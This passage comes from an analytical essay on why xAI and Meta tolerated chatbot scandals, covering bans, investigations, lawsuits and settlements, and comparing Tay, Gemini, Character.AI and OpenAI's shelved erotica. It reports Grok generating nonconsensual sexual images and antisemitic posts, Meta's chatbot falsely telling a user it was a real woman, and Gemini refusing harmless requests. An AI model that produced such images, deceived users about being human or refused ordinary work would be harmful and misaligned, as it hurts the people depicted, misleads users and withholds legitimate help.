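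After the merger, SpaceX began covering the AI business's losses. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI business lost $2.47 billion, and Starlink's profit was less than half that. SpaceX also drew on its cash, which fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion over the quarter, largely because of spending on equipment. X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the same period. That is only 4% of what the company was prepared to lose on AI, so it can easily tolerate the decline.

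The AI business made an operating profit in the third quarter, helped by leasing computing capacity to companies such as Anthropic. Grok's competitors therefore help support the business that makes it. The business still needs a great deal of money for equipment. Its capital spending for the quarter was $16.44 billion (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026), more than four-fifths of SpaceX's total.

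Meta can afford even more. Its advertising business gave it an operating profit of about $83 billion in 2025, and it spent about $72 billion on capital investments, mostly data centers and servers. Those computers also help choose advertisements, so it is hard to tell how much of the money went to chatbots. Meta's headset division lost about $19 billion that year, which suggests that Zuckerberg will keep funding a product he believes in despite large losses.

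An owner who cares only about money is no less hurt by a loss of 60 because another division can cover it. The subsidy matters when the product could not survive without it. Suppose a scandal costs a chatbot startup 60 in sales and scares off its investors, so it closes and loses another 200 in future profits. Its L is 260. The same chatbot inside a large company loses only the 60, because the parent keeps it alive. If spillover costs the parent 200 elsewhere, the large company also stands to lose 260 and should be as careful as the startup. If spillover costs only 40, it stands to lose 100 and should be much less careful.

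LeCun's argument leaves out that a large company may have less to lose than a startup in the chatbot itself, even though it has more to lose in its other businesses. The difference is smaller when investors are generous, as they were when xAI raised $20 billion during a scandal. A startup about to run out of money may also risk reputational damage because it has little left to lose.

### Did joining SpaceX make xAI more careful?

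If having a larger business to protect makes a company more cautious, xAI should have become more careful after SpaceX bought it on 2 February 2026. Most of the conduct described so far came before the purchase, as did the two main restrictions on image editing in January. Merger talks may have contributed to those restrictions if they were already under way, but the public outcry is enough to explain them.

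SpaceX had a great deal at stake between the merger and its June listing, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even after users told it that those people had not consented, according to The Jerusalem Post. In April, NBC News found that Grok was still publishing sexualized images, including some of actors and pop stars. Musk's R-rated standard for Grok Imagine also dates from these months.

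There is less evidence for the months since the listing. The later findings about Grok's political answers do not concern sexual images, and nobody seems to have published a count of such images for that period comparable to the counts from January.

Any improvement after February would be hard to credit to SpaceX, because xAI was also under other pressures. Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store, authorities in several countries were investigating, and Ireland's data-protection regulator opened a large inquiry in the same month as the merger. All of these pressures, along with the coming share sale, should have made xAI more careful, so its failures are more informative than any improvement would be. Grok was still producing such images in April, so the merger is unlikely to have had a large effect by then. It may have had a small one, and an independent xAI might have behaved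 worse.

There was little reason to expect the merger of xAI and SpaceX to have a large effect. Musk already controlled both companies and owned a large part of SpaceX, so any harm Grok did to SpaceX would have cost him money even without the merger. The merger gave SpaceX's other shareholders a reason to care about Grok's behavior, but they can't outvote him.

SpaceX may soon own a business that customers can leave more easily. It said in its third-quarter report that it is evaluating a combination with Tesla. EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026) reports that special committees are studying the idea but that the companies have announced no agreement or terms. If the deal goes ahead, people who are angry about Grok could buy a different car, and damage from Grok would probably spread more to the rest of the company.

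## Investigations, bans, lawsuits and settlements

The law can deal with harm to third parties, which reputational damage mostly does not. A state attorney general can sue SpaceX without ever having been a customer, while a farm that relies on Starlink may have to keep it whatever its owner thinks of Grok. The law did most to discipline the polluters that Karpoff and colleagues studied, so one would expect these two companies to have met the most resistance from the law.

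### How publicity becomes a penalty

A scandal usually leads to legal costs in stages. Press reports prompt an inquiry, which lets officials demand internal documents. These may show what managers knew, which helps officials prove that a violation was willful and ask for a larger penalty.

Meta's most expensive case took five years to go from news reports to a settlement. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, traces it to 2021 reports in The Wall Street Journal that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers. Attorneys general from both parties investigated, 29 states sued in 2023, and Meta settled in August 2026, a week into the trial.

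New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its social networks. The lawsuit also exposed the internal messages about romantic chatbots. Most of those messages date from after the filing.

Legal cost adds a term to the condition for restraint:

w × (p × (L + s × R) + q × F) > G + a

Here q is the chance that the company is penalized, and F is the penalty, including legal fees and sales lost to a ban. Neither depends on customers leaving. In the earlier example with 2% spillover, the expected loss was 50 and the gain was 100, so the legal threat would have to add more than 50 to the expected loss to stop the launch. If the company puts the chance of a penalty at one in four, the penalty must be above 200. If it also expects to pay five years later, at 5% interest, the penalty must be above 255.

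### The countries that blocked Grok

Turkey was the first to act. On 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of the chatbot's content. Prosecutors had objected to insults to President Erdoğan, Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values, not to the praise of Hitler that had made Grok notorious elsewhere. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. The order covered particular posts and did not ban the chatbot.

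Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, both over sexualized images. Indonesia acted under rules that require online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator acted under the country's communications law after deciding that X's replies to its notices relied too heavily on users to report abuse.

Both blocks were short. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X described its new safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, on the condition that it could block Grok again if the violations resumed. The blocks probably cost xAI little money, since Grok's downloads rose worldwide that month. But they gave the two governments bargaining power almost immediately, whereas a fine usually takes years.

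### Inquiries in Europe and California

Five authorities opened or widened major inquiries into Grok or X.

| Authority | Legal basis | Date | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Opened January 2025, later widened to Grok | Criminal penalties |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
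| California's attorney general | State privacy, criminal and unfair-competition law | 14 January 2026 | Civil penalties and court orders |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January 2026 | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | EU data-protection law | 17 February 2026 | Up to 4% of worldwide revenue |

The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks before adding it to the network. This bears on deterrence, because a company can break the duty to assess and reduce risks before anyone is harmed. The Irish regulator is asking whether X lawfully processed the personal data of Europeans whose pictures Grok altered.

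Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, making the French case the only one of the five in which police have searched the company's offices. Prosecutors had begun by investigating X's algorithms, then added Grok's Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes as each came to light. They asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to attend voluntary interviews in April.

Ofcom said in February that its inquiry could examine X but not how the separate Grok app created images, because the Online Safety Act covers only some kinds of chatbot. AI Forensics was still finding the most explicit pictures on that app.

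California was the fastest to issue a formal demand, two days after announcing its inquiry. The attorney general's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites state laws against sexual images of children and helping to create sexually explicit digital images of people without their consent. A cease-and-desist letter is not legally binding on its own, but a company that ignores one will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem.

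None of these inquiries appears to have produced a fine over Grok. In late November 2026, Rankin described an international response of temporary bans and investigations, and The Record still referred to California's case as a probe announced in January. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for matters such as its misleading blue check marks.

### The lawsuits over Grok

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that xAI failed to remove the altered images after she complained. xAI sued her in return, saying its terms of service required her to bring any claim in Texas.

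A group of minors has brought a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* describes how one girl learned from an anonymous Instagram account in December 2025 that someone was sharing pictures of her and other girls on Discord, a chat service. Her case shows that a private claim can be hard to bring, because a victim first has to find out that the picture exists and then work out which tool made it.

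Governments can avoid some of that difficulty by suing over what the company told the public.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Law | Penalty sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | March 2026 | City Consumer Protection Ordinance | Civil penalties |
| Virginia | 23 November 2026 | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | $2,500 per willful violation |
| Oregon | 23 November 2026 | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Civil penalties |
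| New Mexico | 1 December 2026 | Unfair Practices Act | $5,000 per willful violation |

Insurance Journal (2026) reported Baltimore's central claim, that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people while it flooded X with abusive images. The states make similar claims. Oregon, for example, points to X's promise of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and Virginia alleges that the company's January statements about its new restrictions were themselves misleading. Companies trying to repair their reputations tend to announce that they have fixed the problem, but if the fix is incomplete, a state can sue over the announcement too.

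xAI could reply that nobody can have been misled about a chatbot with modes called "Spicy" and "Unhinged". That might help against the charge of deception, but not against Oregon's other charge that the company's conduct was "unconscionable".

According to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), Oregon alleges that Grok lacked industry-standard protections, including adequate attempts to break the product before release, filters on requests and results, and independent evaluations. The state also cites reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the national clearinghouse for such cases, which rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

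The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total includes material that users posted on X without using Grok, and a company that searches harder will report more. Oregon's figures also show, more troublingly, that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI has submitted since the start of 2025, because the rest lacked information they needed.

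xAI told Silverman that its software screens every request before Grok makes an image and checks every result afterwards. It again blamed users. It had already sued one in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into explicit images, Maruf reports in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. The suit may discourage other abusers, but it also depends on the claim that Grok produced such material, which seems at odds with Musk's statement in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors.

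New Mexico's suit is the only one of the four government cases known to name Musk as a defendant. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that Grok made "dozens" of sexualized images of adults and children from New Mexico. According to The Express Tribune, the state also alleges that the companies trained Grok on children's photographs and personal data, and it wants them to give up their profits.

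Naming Musk changes who would bear the cost of a fine. If SpaceX pays a $100 million fine, Musk loses about $46 million through his 46% stake, and the other shareholders lose the rest. If a court orders him to pay it himself, he loses the full amount unless the company reimburses him, as companies often do for their executives. Even $100 million would be trivial beside his wealth, so the prospect of testifying may matter more to him.

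All of these allegations remain unproven. SpaceX has set aside about $530 million for legal claims, but not all of them concern Grok, so this figure is an upper limit on its reserve for Grok. It is a poor guide to what Grok may eventually cost, because American accounting rules require a company to set money aside only once a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it.

### What Meta paid for

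Meta's legal troubles look much worse, but the largest ones have little to do with its chatbots.

| Action | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry led by Josh Hawley | 15 August 2025 | Chatbots |
| Letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies | 25 August 2025 | Chatbots |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders to seven companies | 11 September 2025 | Companion chatbots |
| New Mexico verdict, $375 million | March 2026 | Social media |
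| New Mexico judge's order, $567 million | August 2026 | Mostly social media, with some chatbot rules |
| Settlement with most states, up to $17 billion | August 2026 | Social media |

The first three actions soon followed the Reuters report on Meta's chatbot rules. Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced his inquiry the next day and demanded every version of the Content Risk Standards. The attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies, including xAI, and warned that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children. The FTC ordered Meta, xAI and others to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from longer conversations. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. None of the three actions could impose a fine by itself.

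In New Mexico, the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million. This was less than a fifth of what the state had wanted (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). In August the judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal idea that Gioino compares to air pollution in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026). The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, and banned romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. Meta has said it will appeal.

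Accounts of the national settlement differ on the number of states and the amount. The figure of 29 states covers only those that sued together in federal court in 2023, and many more joined the deal. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts 52 attorneys general, from 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida and New Mexico did not sign. The states put the amount at about $17 billion, while Meta puts it at $18 billion. Meta denies wrongdoing, and the deal still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it.

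The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use, stronger age checks and an independent auditor. Meta must also stop making misleading statements about its safety features, which might cover what it tells parents about chatbots. Otherwise, the listed terms deal with feeds, notifications and time online. No part of the money is known so far to be a penalty for letting chatbots flirt with children.

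Under one term, Meta will pay $5.3 billion of the total, by its own count, only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching limits and each pay a matching share, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta's daily limit for teenagers would then fall from two hours to one. Meta has thus agreed to pay more and accept a stricter rule as long as its rivals have to follow it too. This helps explain why companies resist safeguards. Part of G, the gain from weak safeguards, is the users a company would otherwise lose to less careful competitors, and a rule that applies to everyone removes that part.

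### New laws on companions and fake nudes

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October 2025, two months after the Reuters report, which took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

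This law would have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef, because Meta's chatbot assured him that it was a real woman. It deals less directly with the passage that caused the scandal, because a chatbot can hold a romantic conversation with a 14-year-old without showing explicit pictures or urging any sexual act. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred operators from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could rule out several kinds of harm. He said the bill might amount to a complete ban on chatbots for minors.

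Meta's scandal helped advance these laws, but work on them had already begun. California legislators had introduced the companion bill in January 2025, after cases involving other companies, and New York had passed a companion law that spring. Since then, senators have proposed a federal ban on companion chatbots for minors, and Gioino reported in August 2026 that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was drafting a state bill on chatbots.

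The main federal law on fake nudes, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, predates Grok's image surge. It makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. But platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which would not become enforceable until May 2026, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (January 2026). Until then, the attorneys general could only urge xAI to honor removal requests.

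A duty to remove pictures does not take the tool that makes them off the market. Minnesota has gone further by banning "nudify" apps. Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) mentions that ban alongside the firm's own suit against xAI. Britain's ban on creating such images took effect in February 2026, after the outcry over Grok.

### Immunity, free speech and politics

Both companies have serious legal defenses. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Without it, few companies could afford to run a social network, because any of millions of daily posts might lead to a suit. Meta relied on it against the states. California Attorney General (2026) reports that a court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal the week before the trial and refused to delay the proceedings. The ruling let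 the trial go ahead but did not settle how far the immunity extends.

The Section 230 defense is weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own software writes the answer or draws the picture. xAI can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the idea, as with ordinary editing software, but Grok publishes the result under the company's name in the victim's thread. The states also sued over xAI's own statements about safety, which Section 230 does not obviously protect.

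The free speech objection is strongest against Turkey's action, since Turkish law protects the president from insult, and much weaker when the picture is a fake nude of a real woman. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images that involve no real child, but it left in place the ban on altering pictures of identifiable children. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected.

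Safety rules can also burden people who did nothing wrong. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Gioino that Meta's settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance". A company usually can't identify children without checking adults too.

X called the French investigation politically motivated, and Musk said that British officials wanted an excuse for censorship. In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico are all Democrats, and Musk has been a prominent ally of President Trump. Politics probably played some part in the choice of target, but the same officials have pursued other companies. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, announced his state's $353 million share of the Meta settlement three months before suing over Grok. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits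 that eight states, most of them with Republican attorneys general, filed against OpenAI in October. Many of the claims resemble those against Meta, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement made the states more eager to sue. If so, Meta's payment raised q for every other chatbot company, whatever its owner's politics.

### How the sums compare with revenue

Meta will pay the $17 billion settlement over ten years. The total is about 8.5% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or an average of roughly 0.85% a year. If the payments are equal and interest is 5%, the settlement is worth about $13 billion today. In Fortune (2026), a technology-law scholar described the deal as in effect a 1% tax.

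New Mexico, which went to trial, won $942 million, or about $450 per resident, while the settlement gives the other states at most about $54 per resident. If every state had won as much per resident as New Mexico, Meta would have owed around $150 billion. It therefore had reason to settle, even though legal experts thought the $1.4 trillion maximum penalty it cited in a court filing was unlikely or impossible. Legal expenses of $2.4 billion had already contributed to a rare fall in Meta's profit in the second quarter of 2026.

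SpaceX is much smaller than Meta, so the same penalty would matter more. Its $530 million reserve is 2.8% of its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. The $375 million penalty against Meta, based on a New Mexico jury's finding of 75,000 violations, was 0.2% of Meta's annual revenue but would be 2% of SpaceX's. Even so, SpaceX's AI business lost about $375 million every two weeks in early 2026.

The main uncertainty is how courts will count violations. If Virginia proved a handful of false statements and the court counted each once, the penalty would be a few thousand dollars. Counting one violation for each of a million misled users would raise it to $2.5 billion, or 13% of SpaceX's revenue. Jones has spoken of the "millions of Virginians" with accounts on X, which suggests his office prefers the second method.

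### Which came first, the law or the change

The law did little to stop Grok's image tool before its release. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies asked federal and state authorities to investigate in August 2025. The federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) repeated the request on 5 January, after the surge had begun. No American authority appears to have announced a case over the tool between the two requests, so xAI had little reason to think q was high.

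Legal pressure seems to have mattered more once the images were public. Rankin describes the paywall as a response to the national bans and investigations, but X introduced it on 8 January, two days before Indonesia blocked Grok. By then India had demanded an explanation and Ofcom had contacted the company, so informal pressure may have contributed. When the stronger restriction came on 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened a case. California announced its own case the same day. Apple was also pressing xAI, so regulators were not the only source of pressure. The state lawsuits came ten months later, so they can't have caused either change.

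Meta first deleted the passages about children after Reuters asked about them and before any official had seen them in print. It announced interim rules for teenagers on 29 August 2025, two weeks after Hawley opened his inquiry and four days after the attorneys general wrote. It promised parental controls four days after California's new law, though it must have been working on them for longer. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers.

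Meta's own rules had forbidden romantic chatbot conversations with minors for almost a year when the New Mexico judge banned them. The order still matters because Meta had loosened its limits once before, when Zuckerberg found the chatbots too cautious. Meta would now need a court's permission or a successful appeal to loosen them again in New Mexico.

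## Companies that pulled back, and how xAI and Meta differ from them

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Character.AI each withdrew something or declined to build it when a chatbot embarrassed them or was likely to, at least partly to protect their reputations. These cases are well known and not a fair sample of the industry, but they are similar enough to those of xAI and Meta to test some explanations of what those two companies did.

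### Tay and Gemini

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Users set out to corrupt it, and it was soon denying the Holocaust. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized that Friday, blamed a coordinated attack by some users and took it off Twitter for the foreseeable future. Microsoft gave up very little, because Tay was an experiment and G was close to zero.

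Google had more to lose by retreating, because Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, was its main answer to ChatGPT. Google added an image generator to Gemini at the beginning of February 2024. When users asked for historical figures, the tool sometimes replaced white people with Black, Native American or Asian ones. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Musk, called the company "woke". By 22 February, Google had stopped Gemini from making images of people.

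The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to avoid earlier image generators' mistakes, such as producing sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, a football player. But it had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Part of the scandal therefore came from Google's effort to avoid other scandals. Nearly two years later, xAI gave X users a tool that produced sexual images of real people, combining two kinds of output Google had tried to prevent.

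Raghavan stressed that Gemini was separate from Google's search engine, which he recommended to people who wanted reliable information. Google was trying to keep s in the inequality small by persuading customers not to judge one product by a fault in another.

Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 5.4% in the days after the pause, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. If Alphabet's shares ordinarily move by about 1.5% a day independently of the market, a typical movement over four trading days is about 3%. The 5.1-point gap is therefore larger than chance would usually produce, but not large enough to rule chance out. Investors may also have worried less about the offence than about whether Google could compete with OpenAI after a botched launch.

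Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the images "completely unacceptable". Google planned to bring the feature back within weeks, but it took six months. Google's *New in Gemini*, from late August 2024, announced that paying customers would get it first, in English. The new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively sexual scenes. Google had gone without a prominent feature while trying to catch up with a competitor. xAI, by comparison, released Grok 4 the day after it switched Grok off for praising Hitler.

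### Erotica at Microsoft and OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. He said he wanted to "treat adult users like adults", and told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, took the opposite position. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told a conference on 23 October that simulated erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide" (Rogelberg, 2025, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming*). He called the trend toward erotic chatbots "very dangerous" and said other companies would build them. When Rogelberg asked xAI for comment, it replied "Legacy Media Lies."

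Microsoft's refusal is a case of deterrence, because there was no product to withdraw. But refusing cost Microsoft little revenue, since it earns most of its money from software and cloud services, and few of the businesses that buy them want an erotic chatbot. Microsoft was promoting its own assistant as "human-centered" while its relationship with OpenAI weakened, so the refusal also served as advertising.

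OpenAI had a better reason to go ahead, since it sells subscriptions to consumers and demand for erotic AI content was booming, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected. One problem was that ChatGPT's age-prediction software was wrong more than 10% of the time. If it was wrong that often about minors, it would treat more than 100,000 of every million teenagers as adults. The investor Mark Cuban had predicted the previous October that parents would not trust the age check and would push their children toward other chatbots.

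OpenAI itself confirmed the hold and said it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, says both that the risk was too great and that the feature would not have added much to the business. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained.

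Axios also reports that Grok's images had spooked investors. So xAI's scandal helped to restrain OpenAI, which had not released anything, while xAI raised $20 billion in the same weeks. In the economic models of reputation, customers punish the firm that cheated. Here a competitor held back instead, which left xAI with less competition for people who wanted sexual content and may have increased its gain from offering it.

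### Character.AI

Character.AI is the closest comparison for Meta, because its main product was companion chatbots and many of its users were teenagers. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded it in 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than a billion dollars, though it had no revenue. The founders returned to Google in 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

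Weeks later, in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide as a result of intimate conversations with the chatbots. The same day, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The parties later settled.

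The larger retreat came a year later, on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit until then. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) lists the pressures on the company, including several lawsuits and an FTC inquiry. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it would lose about 10% of its 20 million users, or roughly two million people.

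Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on the chatbots. She also said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or addressed how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its court filing, the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). By the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026), so it would be wrong to conclude that its reputation destroyed it.

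The bankruptcy also put the ban at risk. Forty attorneys general told the court that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). On 2 December the company announced that it had found a buyer, which promised to uphold the platform's safety standards.

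Character.AI was not an integrated firm. It had no search engine or social network to protect, so R was zero, and by LeCun's argument it should have been bolder than Meta. It let teenagers talk freely with companions for years, but cut them off two months before Meta paused teenagers' access to its own characters. A lawsuit that threatens a company's only product can make the company quite cautious.

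### The cases side by side

For Character.AI, the last column measures time from the first lawsuit; for Grok's images, from press reports of 2 January 2026; and for Meta, from the Reuters article of 14 August 2025.

| Case | Who controls the company | Main revenue | Position in chatbots | Who was harmed | Was the conduct advertised? | Exposure to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Tay | Many shareholders | Software, cloud | Experiment | Groups it insulted | No | Within a day |
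| Google, Gemini images | Two founders; a hired executive runs it | Advertising | Catching up | Mainly people who took offence | No | Days |
| Microsoft, erotica | Many shareholders | Software, cloud | Behind ChatGPT | Nobody | The refusal was | Never built |
| OpenAI, erotica | A nonprofit appoints the board | Subscriptions | Leader | Nobody | Yes, in advance | Shelved before launch |
| Character.AI | Founders left in 2024 | Subscriptions, but little revenue | Companion specialist | Young users (alleged) | Companions, yes; sexual talk with minors, no | Same day for first limits, a year for the ban |
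| xAI, July 2025 posts | Musk, who also runs it | Advertising, subscriptions | Challenger | Jews and others, on and off X | Bluntness, yes; praise of Hitler, no | Same day |
| xAI, images | Musk, who also runs it | Advertising, subscriptions | Challenger, growing fast | Mostly women who had not consented | "Spicy", yes; nonconsensual images, no | 6 days to a paywall, 12 to a block |
| Meta, companions | Zuckerberg, who also runs it | Advertising | Behind on models, huge reach | Young users | Companions, yes; romance with minors, no | 2 weeks to interim rules, 5 months to the pause |

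The companies that pulled back differ from xAI and Meta more in what they kept afterwards than in how quickly they acted. Google brought its tool back with strict limits on real people and minors, while xAI kept "Spicy" and Grok's permission to be politically incorrect. xAI switched Grok off about as quickly as Microsoft had switched off Tay, and Meta paused teenagers' access to its characters sooner after exposure than Character.AI did. Meta looks slower if one counts from The Wall Street Journal's report of April 2025, nine months before the pause.

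### Weighing the explanations

Google's retreat is hard to explain by owner control, the most common explanation for why some companies pull back and others don't. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in February 2024 through shares with ten votes each. Google and Meta both relied on advertising, had founders who could outvote all other shareholders, and trailed OpenAI in chatbots. Yet Google withdrew its feature for six months, while Zuckerberg pressed his staff to loosen Meta's limits.

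Google's founders could dismiss Pichai, whereas Zuckerberg controls the votes at Meta himself. That leaves a narrower explanation, in which a low w matters most when the person with the votes also runs the product. Comparing the two companies is not a clean test of this, because Gemini's mistakes were public and easy to photograph, while Meta's chatbot conversations were private.

xAI's two scandals make a better-controlled comparison, since the owner was the same in both. Control therefore can't explain why the company acted within hours on the posts but took six days over the images. The difference in gain can explain it, because few customers wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler, while the image tool was helping to bring in new users. Even if bad images are harder to filter than bad posts, xAI could have stopped the harm by turning off edits to pictures of people, as Google had turned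 off all pictures of people.

A challenger's need for attention probably explains "Unhinged Mode" better than it explains image editing on X. Grok had become far more popular during 2025, so xAI was much less obscure when it released image editing, its most damaging feature. OpenAI and xAI both wanted to sell sexual content, and OpenAI, the market leader, shelved it while xAI released it. But the two companies also differ in ownership and in how much their investors objected, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of market position. Google is evidence against this explanation, because it was also trying to catch up in early 2024 and still paused.

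The term a in the inequality represents an audience that welcomes the conduct. Tay and Grok are comparable because both produced antisemitic posts on the same social network and both companies acted within a day. Microsoft had no customers who wanted an outspoken chatbot, so it dropped the product. xAI had such customers, and it put permission to be politically incorrect into Grok 4's instructions. But a willing audience isn't enough by itself to keep a company from pulling back. OpenAI gave up a feature that people wanted, and Character.AI gave up two million users.

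Political protection is the explanation with the least support. It may help explain why xAI kept its federal business, but no other company in the table had a comparable ally, so there is no pair of companies to test it with. The timing also counts against it. Meta loosened its limits in 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office, and a Republican senator later led an inquiry into the result. Musk was publicly quarreling with Trump in July 2025. Protection in Washington might have lowered the chance of a federal penalty for the January images, but it did not stop Indonesia and Malaysia from blocking Grok.

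The remaining explanation is error, which clearly accounts for some of these cases. Gemini and the July version of Grok failed in a similar way, because each company had corrected for a bias it disliked and pushed the model too far in the other direction. Google was trying hard to avoid offence and still caused a scandal, so an offensive output alone is weak evidence of recklessness. A better test is whether the company removes the cause once it knows about it. By that test, Gemini looks like an error and the July posts look partly like one. Meta's permission for romance with minors does not look like an error, because staff had warned about it and the messages from early 2024 describe nearly the same limit. Grok's image tool does not look like one either, given the warning xAI received in August 2025.

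The explanation that best fits these cases is that companies tolerate reputational damage when they expect a large gain and have a founder who both controls the company and makes its product decisions. xAI's image tool and Meta's companions met both conditions. Google's founders controlled the company, but it had a hired chief executive. OpenAI had a willing audience, but its investors' objections mattered. But with eight cases and at least as many differences between them, another combination could fit about as well.

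### Late, but not never

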